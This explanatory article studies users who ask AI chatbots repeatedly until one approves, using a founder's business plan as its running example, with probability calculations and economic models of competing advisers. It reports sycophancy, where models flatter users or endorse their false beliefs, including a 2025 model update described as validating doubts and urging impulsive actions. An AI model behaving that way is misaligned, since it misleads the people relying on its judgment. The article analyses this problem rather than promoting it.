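# Shopping across AI models for a favourable answer

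## What it means to shop for an answer

Shopping for an answer means asking one or more AI models repeatedly until one gives the answer the user wants, and then relying on that answer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue whatever a user types. People ask them about illness, contracts, quarrels and money, and a user who dislikes a reply can easily get another by pressing a button, asking a different company's model, or running a model of their own.

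Suppose a founder has written a plan for a small business and hopes to hear that it is sound. The founder pastes the plan into a chatbot and asks whether it will work. The chatbot answers that it probably won't, because the rent is too high for the projected sales. The founder asks again and gets a gentler version of the same answer. A second company's chatbot also raises doubts. A third calls the plan promising, with a few things to watch. The founder closes the other windows and signs the lease.

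The founder could have got this yes without any of the models being bad. Even the third chatbot may give discouraging replies to most plans like this one.

### The terms

A favourable answer is the one the user hoped for, whether or not it is true. When a business plan is sound, for example, the favourable answer is also the right one.

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence should be true. Checking this takes many forecasts and their outcomes, so a single reply can't show it. If the founder's shop fails after a 70% forecast of success, the forecast may still have been good. A well-calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. If half of all plans of this kind fail, a model that gave every plan a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the founder judge their own plan.

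In practice, a model will seldom give the founder a numerical probability. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, tells them to express uncertainty in ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "it might be" and to give percentages only on request. The founder therefore has to guess how much doubt "probably not" expresses, and can bias that guess somewhat towards the lease.

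Candour means saying plainly what the evidence supports, even when the user will not like it. A reply that says almost nothing, such as "success depends on many factors", lacks candour even if it contains no miscalibrated claim. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, calls deliberately vague answers of this sort "epistemic cowardice" and treats them as a breach of honesty. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic also lists what it looked for when it searched conversations for the opposite of flattery: a willingness to push back, positions that hold when the user challenges them, and praise in proportion to the merit of the idea. A candid reply can still be kind, for example by breaking the news about the rent gently.

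Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, support or flatter the user more than the evidence warrants. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the word's use in AI to a 2021 discussion by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who described sycophants as people who do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy". It then traces the word through work by Perez and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues on models that repeat a user's own views back to them. Definitions still differ. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) count a reply as sycophantic when it endorses a false belief that the user has signalled, which makes sycophancy easy to measure. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires only that affirming the user has displaced independent judgment, even if the reply endorses nothing false.

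The business plan calls for the wider definition of sycophancy because nobody yet knows whether the shop will survive. There may be no false statement to catch, but the approval can still be stronger than the evidence supports. The definition also has to exclude deserved approval, such as telling a founder that a good plan is good. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies only "inappropriate agreement", meaning agreement where the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance.

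Resampling means giving the same model the same prompt (the text a user submits) again to get another randomly drawn answer. The founder's second try with the first chatbot was resampling if the founder started a new conversation instead of arguing. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download. Anyone can then run and alter the model outside its developer's control, so a founder with some technical skill could retrain one to be encouraging about business plans.

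The agreement rate, *p*, is the chance that one answer from one model is favourable. The ecosystem agreement rate, *A*, is the chance that a user who keeps asking across the available models gets at least one favourable answer. A developer has a good deal of control over its own model's *p*, but no developer controls *A*, because it depends on all the available models and on the user's patience. *A* can be close to 1 even when every model's *p* is modest.

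How fast *A* climbs depends on whether the models' answers are correlated, meaning that they tend to be right or wrong together. If all three chatbots learned from much the same text and misjudge rents in the same way, the second and third opinions add less than they seem to. Correlation makes it harder for a shopper to get a different answer after the first no, but it also makes it harder for someone who honestly wants a check to catch a mistake.

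### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model composes its verdict on the founder's plan one word at a time rather than retrieving a stored one. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, and software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026), a law review article about judges who consult chatbots, gives the example of an OpenAI model that, after the words "have a nice", assigns a probability of 47.7% to "day" and 9.8% to "weekend". Most draws make no difference, but an early one occasionally changes the rest of the reply.

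In their best illustration, Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. The answer was yes. Grimmelman and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same two questions and got a no. The two definitions of "landscaping" were similar, but small differences in their wording changed the answer to the second question. So the history of a chat matters even when the user has typed exactly the same thing, and it presumably matters more when the user has spent ten minutes describing how excited they are about the shop.

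The wording of a question can also produce a favourable answer, even on the first attempt. "Is this plan sound?" and "What are the strengths of this plan?" are different questions, but a hopeful founder may take the reply to either as a verdict. Oleg Urminsky, speaking on Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), describes research suggesting that people often search in narrow ways and so get results that confirm what they already believed. OpenAI's Model Spec sets the goal that, on objective questions, the facts in a reply should not change with the phrasing, but this is not evidence that OpenAI's models meet that goal.

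Training also makes models differ. Companies use different text, raters and rules, and successive versions of one company's model can disagree. Most developers also tune their models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns from those picks to score replies, and the first model then trains towards high scores. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that people tend to like agreement, and if the raters share that taste, the scores will favour agreement too.

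Shapira and colleagues work out how training on these scores changes a model's replies. In the idealised case, the trained model's chance of giving a particular reply is its old chance multiplied by *e* to the power *βr*, rescaled so that all the chances add up to one. Here *r* is the reply's score and *β* measures how strongly the training favours high-scoring replies. For example, suppose that before this stage a model approves of an unsound plan 40% of the time, that approving replies score one point higher than discouraging ones, and that *β* is 1. Approval then gets a weight of 0.4 × 2.72, or 1.09, against 0.6 for discouragement, so its share rises to 64%. With *β* at 2, it rises to 83%.

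By the same formula, a model that initially approved of the plan only 1% of the time would still approve less than 3% of the time at *β* = 1, because there was so little approval to amplify. And if raters gave higher scores to replies that pointed out the rent, training would push approval down, since RLHF passes on whatever preferences the raters have. Bhattacharjee and colleagues doubt that these preferences explain as much as people have assumed. They also look at automated judges, which developers use in place of human raters and may instruct to reward "supportiveness", and at the user profiles that chatbots receive along with a question.

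At least one company has publicly described the process going wrong. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it wrote that the changes had weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

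### Comparing answers and shopping for one

Asking several models is often sensible. Participants in *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of everyday use, checked one model's key claims with another when they needed to be sure of them. Those in *LLMartini* (2025) skimmed several outputs, compared them, and often combined parts of each. Resampling also has honest uses. In *AI Never Gets Tired of You Asking*, Taylor (2024) recommends "self-consistency sampling", in which the user generates many replies to one question to find the right answer, typically by taking the most common one.

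A user who consults several models is shopping if they drop the answers that disappoint them, instead of weighing every answer as they would in an honest comparison.

The founder's mistake was to ignore the three discouraging replies. Stopping at the first yes is harmless in itself, because a founder who does so and counts every reply still has three discouraging ones and one encouraging one, and can act on that fairly discouraging record. A person could also decide in advance how many models to ask and still shop among the replies by keeping only the favourable ones.

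There are good reasons for dropping an answer. If the first chatbot misread monthly rent as weekly rent, its verdict is worthless and the founder should ignore it. A fair test is whether the founder would also have rejected a yes based on the same error. If the founder finds cheaper premises and asks again, the models are judging a new plan, and the earlier noes no longer fully apply. It is harder to judge cases where the founder keeps the same plan but adds a paragraph about how loyal the customers will be. That paragraph might give relevant information that the first model lacked, or it might just push the next model towards a yes, and the founder may not be sure which.

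### What the answer is for

Suppose the founder wants the yes to settle their own mind. They have seen all four replies, so everything they need to discount the yes is in their memory or chat history. The problem is closer to wishful thinking than deception, and more information probably wouldn't fix it.

Suppose the founder prints out the third chatbot's reply and shows it to a bank, or to a spouse whose savings are also at stake. The spouse sees only the favourable answer and doesn't know that three other replies went the other way. A reasonable person in that position will assume the founder asked once and got this reply, and will give it more weight than it deserves. Knowing about the other three replies would help a great deal.

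Courts face this second situation when someone offers them a chatbot's reading of a contract or a statute. In a later case, Newsom ran each query ten times and discussed how the outputs varied, which lets readers see the spread. Such disclosure has limits, because, as Grimmelmann and colleagues point out, anyone who uses a model this way makes many small choices of model, phrasing and settings, and some of them go unreported even in footnotes. A person can select a favourable answer through these choices without noticing. The two uses also overlap when a founder who has already talked themselves into the plan shows the printout in good faith.

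### The two questions

Does any single model's calibration still matter when users can shop around? And does candour need industry-wide rules or standards because no developer can secure it alone?

A more candid model can help some users even if others go elsewhere for the answer they want. The first chatbot's "probably not" was well founded but only delayed the founder by a few minutes, and a pessimist about single models would conclude that making a model more candid mostly sends users elsewhere. But another user reads the first reply, recalculates the rent and never consults a second chatbot. Someone who consults all three and weighs their replies benefits from each well-calibrated one. Even among shoppers, a low *p* means more attempts, and some will give up. The effect of making one model more candid therefore depends on how many people shop, how long they persist, and how much *A* changes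 as a result.

The case for coordination depends on how developers respond when users shop for answers. If users move to agreeable models, a developer that is alone in insisting on candour loses customers and has a reason to make its own model more agreeable. A common standard would remove that reason, but only for the developers it covers. One agreeable model outside it, or one altered copy of an open-weight model, could keep *A* high for anyone who knew where to find it. If the standard made models more alike, it might also make their mistakes more alike. Candour might be worth having in individual models even without a common standard.

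Few studies examine shopping directly by following people who hope for a particular answer, recording every reply they get, and seeing which one they act on. The economist El Hadi Caoui notes that little is known even about how consumers evaluate and choose among models. Most of the evidence therefore comes from work on separate parts of the process. Probability theory shows how much a yes is worth after several attempts, under stated assumptions about how the answers depend on each other. Economists have modelled and simulated advisers who compete for clients. Tests of language models yield estimates of *p* and of correlation for particular questions, and experiments on people show which adviser they prefer when given a choice. Usage data can show how many people use more than one chatbot, but a log of someone opening a second one doesn't show whether that person is checking an answer or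 shopping for one.

The closest thing to a long record of shopping for opinions comes from markets without AI, where companies choose their own credit-rating agencies and auditors, and patients look for a doctor who will prescribe. These clients often have a lot at stake, but they have to find another professional and usually pay for the visit, and the professional may risk losing a licence. The founder only had to open another browser tab. Finally, existing laws and company policies show what candour anyone has so far tried to require of a model, and who would have to meet the requirement.

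## What asking again does to the value of a yes

Suppose that each of *n* chatbots has the same chance *p* of approving the founder's plan, and that no chatbot's answer depends on any other's. Each fails to approve with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* fail together with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In every other case the founder gets at least one yes. The ecosystem agreement rate is therefore

*A* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

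With *p* = 0.2, each chatbot would reject the plan four times in five, but if the founder asks five chatbots, the chance of getting at least one approval is 67% (*A* = 1 − 0.8⁵).

By the same formula, the founder has to consult about two models for an even chance of at least one yes if *p* is 30%, seven if it is 10% and 69 if it is 1%. Lowering *p* from 10% to 1% therefore makes a yes about ten times as much work to get. There probably aren't 69 chatbots whose answers are independent, and few people would consult them all if there were. The formula takes *n* as given, so how many models people actually consult has to be found by observation.

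### What the yes is worth

Suppose that half of all plans like this one are sound, and that each model correctly judges 70% of sound plans and 70% of unsound ones. Out of 100 sound plans and 100 unsound ones, a single model approves 70 of the sound plans and 30 of the unsound ones. So a plan with one model's approval has a 70% chance of being sound, and a model that attaches 70% confidence to its approvals is perfectly calibrated.

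Now the founder asks three models and reports only that at least one approved. The probability of getting at least one approval is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, for a sound plan and 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, for an unsound one. Only 60% of the plans that get an approval are sound.

| Models asked | Sound plans with at least one yes | Unsound plans with at least one yes | Chance that a plan with at least one yes is sound |
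|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 97% | 66% | 60% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 83% | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 51% |

The last column falls towards 50% because the founder started with a 50% chance that the plan was sound. If only 20% of such plans were sound, a yes from one model would raise the chance to 37%, but at least one yes in ten tries would leave it at roughly 20%. A yes is evidence only to the extent that sound plans get one more often than unsound plans do, and after ten tries almost every plan has at least one.

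The yes that the founder picks out is less reliable than its stated confidence, even though each model is calibrated across all its answers. It is still stated with 70% confidence, but when there are ten models to pick from, it is right 51% of the time. More accurate models slow this decline but don't stop it. If each model is right 90% of the time, a yes picked from ten models is right 61% of the time.

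In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) measured a drop of this kind in software. They had a model estimate the probability that each candidate answer to a problem was correct. Of the individual answers it rated 80–90% likely to be correct, 92% were. When they took only the highest-scoring of 32 candidates for each problem, the share correct in the same confidence band fell to 78%. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew with the number of candidates in all 126 of their runs. Their system selected for high confidence, whereas the founder selects for good news, so the result applies to shopping only by analogy. But it shows that a model's calibration on single answers can fail to hold for selected answers, even when the model hasn't changed.

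### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a closely related problem in decision theory. Suppose someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, so that its errors average out to zero, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because picking the highest estimate favours overestimates as well as better options. In the paper's example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all truly worth zero, and their estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

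Suppose the founder's plan deserves a 5 out of ten, and chatbots' marks scatter around 5 with a standard deviation of one. A founder who asks three chatbots and keeps the best mark will get 5.85 on average. With ten chatbots, the average rises to about 6.5.

In a blog post called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the optimizer's decision in such cases need not be a bad one, and that the error is expecting too much of the chosen option. He accepts a reader's comparison with the winner's curse, in which the contractor who wins a job with the lowest bid has very likely underestimated what it will cost.

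Gelman's defence doesn't apply to the founder. Smith and Winkler's chooser must take one of several different options, and the highest estimate is often a reasonable guide to which. The founder has several estimates of one plan, so it makes sense to average them. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives an expected disappointment of 0.85 when the three options are equally good, 0.54 when their true values lie one unit apart and 0.07 when they lie three apart, because real differences then settle the choice. Several opinions about a single plan always match the equal case, where picking the highest estimate leads to the most disappointment and can't get the founder a better plan.

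Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to pull each estimate back towards what one believed before seeing it. Zhuang and colleagues similarly refit the stated confidence on answers that have already been selected, using the number of candidates as one input. This brings confidence to within 2.7 percentage points of accuracy across 184 settings. The correction depends on knowing how many candidates there were, and somebody looking at the founder's printout usually doesn't know that.

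### Counting every answer

The harm comes from discarding answers. Suppose two models say no and a third says yes. Starting from even odds, each no multiplies the odds that the plan is sound by 3/7, and the yes multiplies them by 7/3. The yes cancels one no, leaving odds of 3 to 7, or a 30% chance that the plan is sound.

The same arithmetic applies to founders who ask up to three models and stop at the first yes. Their plan is sound 70% of the time if that yes comes from the first model, 50% if it comes from the second, and 30% if it comes from the third. Weighted by how often each case occurs, these figures average to the 60% in the table. A founder who remembers how many noes came first can use the figure for their own case, but someone who has forgotten the noes, or never heard of them, can only use the average.

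By the same reasoning, five yeses out of five multiply even odds by 7/3 five times, which gives about 69 to 1, or a probability of about 99%. Consulting five independent models is therefore a very good check, as long as every answer is counted.

A bank or a spouse is in a weaker position. The same three encouraging printouts mean a 93% chance of a sound plan if the founder asked three models, but a 3% chance if the founder asked ten and the other seven said no. Economists have studied the general problem. In Lou (2023), *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, the sender can prove the outcome of every experiment they show, but cannot prove that they have shown them all. In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), the receiver doesn't know how much data the sender started with.

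A bank can allow for this by guessing how many models its applicants ask, but it then discounts every yes, including those from founders who asked only once. Suppose that half of founders ask one model, that half ask up to ten, and that all of them apply if they get a yes. Then 57% of the plans that reach the bank with a yes are sound. If a founder asked only once and got a yes, the plan is 70% likely to be sound, but the bank treats it as 57% likely.

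Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how large this problem could be in social science, where researchers use language models to label texts and then test whether two groups of texts differ. They reran 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and five to seven wordings of the prompt for each task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Where labels made by people showed no real difference, a single combination of model and prompt still produced one in 26% to 33% of cases, depending on the model. This rate is the counterpart of *p*. For 94.4% of these hypotheses, at least one combination produced the false finding, and this share is the counterpart of *A*.

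When a difference was real, some combination also detected it 96.2% of the time. So a reader who starts from even odds that a difference is real, and learns only that somebody found a set-up that shows one, should raise that probability to about 50.5%. Baumann and colleagues' figures describe what a determined researcher could find; they didn't catch anyone searching through set-ups in this way. They recommend that researchers commit to their set-ups beforehand and report every combination they try, so that readers see the noes as well as the yeses.

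### Asking the same model again

Resampling mostly doesn't bring fresh judgment, although everything so far has assumed that each answer does. If a model approves the plan in 30% of draws, a founder who tries ten times will see at least one yes 97% of the time, since 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97. From a hundred draws, the founder would learn the model's approval rate fairly precisely but almost nothing more about rents or customers. Any bias in the model's judgment would also remain, however many times the founder asked.

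Whether the answers are independent matters most when they agree. If ten independent models, each right 70% of the time, all said yes, the plan would almost certainly be sound. But if one model is right 70% of the time and gives the same answer about a plan every time, ten yeses from it are still only 70% likely to be right.

Real models come close to this. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. On 77% of the questions, at least four in five of its answers agreed, and on 48% of those the majority answer was wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with and without reasoning, the mode in which they write out their working before they answer. On the same kind of science question, two wrong answers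 from the smaller model matched 65% of the time with reasoning off and 77% with it on. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so it doesn't follow that users should turn it off. But when a model using reasoning is wrong, asking again will tend to produce the same wrong answer.

Repeated draws do reveal the model's own uncertainty. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses the frequency of an answer over many draws as one of its measures of a model's confidence. If the model instead stated that uncertainty, replying "about a 30% chance" every time, the founder would learn from one reply what a hundred draws would have shown, and asking again would not produce a more favourable answer. When the model gives only a verdict, the same 30% produces an occasional yes, and a founder who wants one can keep asking until it appears.

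Stating doubt in each answer therefore protects against resampling, while expressing it only through the proportion of yeses and noes does not. A model that says "no" seven times and "yes" three times may be representing its uncertainty accurately over many answers, but someone hoping for a yes will not consider them all.

The protection depends on the stated confidence being accurate and steady. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well for two recent models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 99 trivia questions. A right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one in about 95% of comparisons. Agreement with three further sampled answers did worse, at under 80%, because all three matched the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's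 nine errors and two of Claude's eight. These figures are rough because there were so few errors.

Meyer and colleagues also kept the answer fixed and reworded the request for the model's confidence, which changed the reported figure by four to eight points on average. A founder could perhaps raise a 30% to a 38% by trying different wordings, but that would be weak grounds for signing a lease.

The weaker models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), by contrast, answered only 16% to 29% of a set of ten-option questions correctly. Their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy, so a stated probability from a model like that is no more informative than a plain yes.

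Hedging phrases can convey some of the information that numbers do. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) compares each claim in a reply with repeated samples from the same model and chooses a hedging phrase based on how far they agree. It matches phrases to levels of agreement using the numerical meanings that people attach to 35 expressions between "impossible" and "definite". With such a scheme, the founder would have less room to decide what "probably not" means.

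### How far selection can push a model

A shopper who keeps regenerating a reply until a pleasing one appears is in effect doing what developers call best-of-*n* sampling, which means drawing *n* replies, scoring each one and keeping the highest. The shopper scores replies by how welcome they are. The limits established for best-of-*n* therefore also apply to what a shopper can get out of a single model.

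The usual measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible answer, take the logarithm of its probability after selection divided by its probability before, and then average this over the answers that selection delivers. Zero means that selection has changed nothing. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the divergence can never exceed

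log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

with natural logarithms. For ten draws this is 2.30 − 0.90, or 1.40, and for a hundred draws only 3.62. Ten times the effort buys well under three times the shift.

Beirami and colleagues show that this expression, which earlier papers had treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. Their example is a model that answers yes or no with equal probability. Selection can at most make yes certain, which doubles its probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however many draws one takes. The model that approves in 30% of draws also stays below the bound, with a divergence of about 1.05 for ten draws.

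Keeping the best of *n* draws makes any given answer at most *n* times as likely as it is in a single draw. If a model gives a reply once in a thousand draws, the chance of getting it in ten tries is at most one in a hundred. Resampling can therefore exploit a model's readiness to approve, but ten or twenty tries are unlikely to get a yes from a model that almost never approves. This limit no longer holds if the founder switches to another company's chatbot, which may approve more readily.

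### When the models share an answer

Different companies' models are not independent either. A simple way to represent this is to suppose that with probability *r* all the models give one common answer, and that otherwise they answer independently. Then

*A* = *rp* + (1 − *r*)[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The first term covers the cases where the models share an answer and it is yes, and the second covers the cases where they answer independently. With *p* = 0.2 and five models, *A* falls from 67% when *r* is zero to 39% when *r* is 0.6. If the models are independent, *A* climbs towards 100% as the founder asks more of them. At *r* = 0.6 it can never pass 52%, because 48% of the time every model gives the same no.

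If models are again right 70% of the time but the correlation *r* is 0.6, a shopper's "at least one yes out of five" gives a 61% chance that the plan is sound. That is up from 55%, because an unsound plan is now less likely to get a yes from any of the five. For someone who compares the answers honestly, five yeses out of five give 73%, down from 99%, so the last four yeses add only about three points to the first. A mixed record such as two noes and a yes still gives 30%, because disagreement shows that the models weren't all giving one common answer.

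Anyone who counts every answer therefore has to give agreement less weight to allow for shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested AI models as judges of other models' work. In up to 28% of comparisons, treating every judge's vote as independent produced a statistically significant winner where a test that allowed for shared errors found none. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

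The formula does not determine *r*, and a single number is a crude way to describe how models resemble one another. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) divides cases into easy ones and hard ones, on which every system does worse, and otherwise treats the systems as independent. To match the record of commercial services that classify speech, faces and text, roughly a quarter of cases had to be about three and a half times as error-prone as average. If a quarter of business plans were likewise about three and a half times as likely as average to get undeserved approval, five models with an average *p* of 0.2 would give an *A* of about 37%. That is close to the 39% above, but it assumes that undeserved approval is easy to find for some plans and not for most.

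When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, each with at least five prompts, there were 35 or more set-ups to choose from. At least one of these gave a false finding for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no real difference. About four independent set-ups would have given the same rate, so dependence between set-ups makes shopping harder. But shopping still raises the chance of a false finding far above the 27% or so from a single set-up.

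### What one candid model changes

Now suppose that the plan is unsound and that each of five independent models would approve it half the time. *A* is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. If one developer makes its model so candid that it never approves such a plan, *A* falls to 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. A founder who is willing to ask every model is only three percentage points less likely to get a yes. For a founder who asks only the candid model, the chance of an undeserved yes falls from 50% to zero.

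People who ask a few models and then give up fall between these two. If a founder consults the candid model and one other, the chance of a yes falls from 75% to 50%. With two others, it falls from 88% to 75%. In general, the reduction equals the candid model's old *p* multiplied by the chance that every other model the founder asks says no. In this example, the reduction halves with each further model, but with three models it is still more than 12 points.

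One developer's effect on shoppers is even smaller when the models' answers are correlated through a shared answer. At *r* = 0.6, the same change lowers *A* by just over one point, from 69% to 68%, because shoppers can still get a yes from the other four models whenever the shared answer is yes.

That calculation assumes that the model improves equally on all plans, and Toups and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. They followed commercial classifiers from 2020 to 2022 and found that when one improved, it did so mostly on cases that its rivals already had right. In one example, Amazon's system for judging the sentiment of reviews, both rivals had already been right on 65% of the corrected cases, although such cases made up only 34% of the system's errors. Toups and colleagues consider this disappointing because people whom every system fails gain little. But each such correction also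 means that someone shopping for a wrong answer can no longer get it from any of the three systems. The services they studied were much simpler than chatbots, and some also made new errors as they improved, so this is only a hint that the three-point figure may be too low.

A founder who weighs every answer also gains when only one of the models is better. In the earlier example, two noes and a yes left a 30% chance that the plan was sound when all three models were right 70% of the time. If one of the noes comes from a model that is right 90% of the time, it multiplies the odds by 1/9 instead of 3/7, and the chance falls to 10%. But the founder has to know which model is more accurate to give its answer the extra weight.

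If every founder asked all five models, making one developer's model fully candid would stop about 3% of those with unsound plans from getting an undeserved yes. If nine in ten founders asked only one model, split evenly across the five, and the rest asked all five, the same change would stop about 9% from getting one, nearly all of them that developer's own users.

For people who ask only one model, each developer that makes its model candid adds the same gain. For persistent shoppers, the gain grows with each developer, from three percentage points for the first to fifty for the last. As the five models become candid one after another, *A* falls from 97% to 94%, 88%, 75%, 50% and finally zero.

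## Theories of competition between advisers

The calculations so far took each model's agreement rate as given, but a developer chooses how candid to make its model, knowing that users can go to a rival. Economists have studied this kind of competition between advisers for decades, mostly among lobbyists, drug companies and newspapers. In some of their theories, rivals expose whatever the others leave out, while in other theories they compete to tell clients what they already believe. The theories reach different results largely because they make different assumptions about the client.

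### Rivals who want opposite things

The founder's prospective landlord wants the founder to sign the lease. Suppose that another landlord, with an empty shop across the road, wants the founder to walk away. Both know the local rents, and each can hold documents back but can't forge them. If the rent is high for the street, the rival landlord gains by showing the founder the figures, and if it is low, the first landlord does.

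Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, analysed contests of this kind. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, sum up one result: if, in every possible state of the world, some party wants that state known, then everything comes out in the only equilibrium. (An equilibrium is a set of choices that no party would want to change on its own.)

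Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between advisers may be unnecessary when the client assumes the worst about anyone who withholds information, and also knows the subject and the advisers' motives. If a founder assumes the worst about any landlord who won't show how the rent compares with others in the street, the landlord with the lowest rent will show the figures. Silence then suggests a higher rent, so the landlord with the second-lowest rent will show them too, and so on until only the most expensive landlord has nothing to gain by showing them.

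Competition is not generally enough for clients who lack that knowledge or shrewdness, although it helps if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. It may even harm them. *Competition over Agents with Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler, 2005) models firms selling to consumers who have trouble interpreting statistics. As competition increases, these firms put more effort into confusing their customers, who can end up worse off.

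Unlike what the two landlords say, much of what a chatbot tells the founder is a judgment, which the founder can't check the way one checks a document. The landlord across the road also profits if the founder doesn't sign this particular lease, but no chatbot company does. A company can profit from giving the warning only if founders value warnings enough to stay with it.

### When a firm can report only on itself

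Competition can also keep clients uninformed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two companies each make a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for each customer. Half of the customers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half are cautious and buy the better-looking drug only if it is more likely than not to work for them. Each company decides whether to release information that would let every customer learn whether its own drug will work for them.

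If neither company releases anything, each sells to 25% of customers, because the cautious half buy nothing. If both do, each sells to 34%. But if only one does, four in five customers learn that its drug won't work for them, and those of them who always buy something buy from its rival. The silent company then sells to 40% of customers and the open one to 20%. Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so both stay silent, although both would sell more if both were open. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas.

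The outcome changes if each company can also release information about the other's drug. Each then wants to reveal the truth about its rival's drug, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this into a condition they call "Blackwell-connected", under which each adviser, acting alone, can bring about any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. When this condition holds, competing advisers never reveal less than they would if they colluded.

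Chatbots come close to meeting this condition, since any of them can point out that the rent is too high, whatever the others say. But the theorem guarantees only that competing companies reveal no less than colluding ones would, and colluding companies would reveal little if they would all rather please the founder. The theorem also assumes that the client takes in everything that anyone reveals. A shopper who discards the discouraging replies loses the information about the rent, even though one of the models provided it.

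Other theories examine how advisers behave as clients get more of them to choose from. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models rivals who each promote their own proposal and choose how much to reveal about it. Each rival reveals more as the number of rivals grows, and disclosure becomes complete as that number grows without limit. In a laboratory experiment, *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) found that two competing advisers together revealed more than a single adviser, but not everything.

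The founder's search from chatbot to chatbot most resembles the one in *Competitive Information Disclosure in Search Markets*, where buyers go from seller to seller to learn which product suits them. If sellers can't see what a buyer already believes, there is an equilibrium in which they reveal everything as the cost of searching falls to zero. If they can see it, there is an equilibrium in which they reveal only as much as a monopolist would. Asking another chatbot takes almost no effort, which favours disclosure. But founders often tell a chatbot what they believe and what the last one said, which may remove this pressure to disclose.

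### How biased models could add up to good advice

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue that users can do well even if no available model is aligned with their interests. In their theory, each provider fixes in advance how its model will respond to users. The user talks to the models and then acts, and each provider cares about what the user does.

Their central assumption is that the user's interests lie close to some weighted average of the providers' interests. (The set of all such averages is called the convex hull.) Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the value to the user of taking action *a* when the state of the world is *y*, and let *U*₁ to *U*ₖ be the corresponding values for *k* providers. There must be weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and adding up to one, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state

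|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is a small number. The user doesn't have to know the weights.

For example, suppose a doctor consults three medical models, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each model's objective includes the patient's recovery but also favours its sponsor's drug. On a scale where 1 is the best outcome for the patient, each company values a prescription for its own drug at an extra 0.3. Averaging the three companies' values adds 0.1 to every drug, so the biases cancel and the average ranks the drugs by the doctor's own aim, the patient's recovery.

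Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium the user does at most 2*ε* worse than with a perfectly aligned model. In their proof, any provider could have switched to giving the most helpful advice possible, which would have led the doctor to the best treatment. In an equilibrium no provider wants to switch, so each likes the actual outcome at least as much as the one perfect advice would bring. The same is true for any weighted average of the providers' interests, and one such average is nearly identical to the doctor's own interests.

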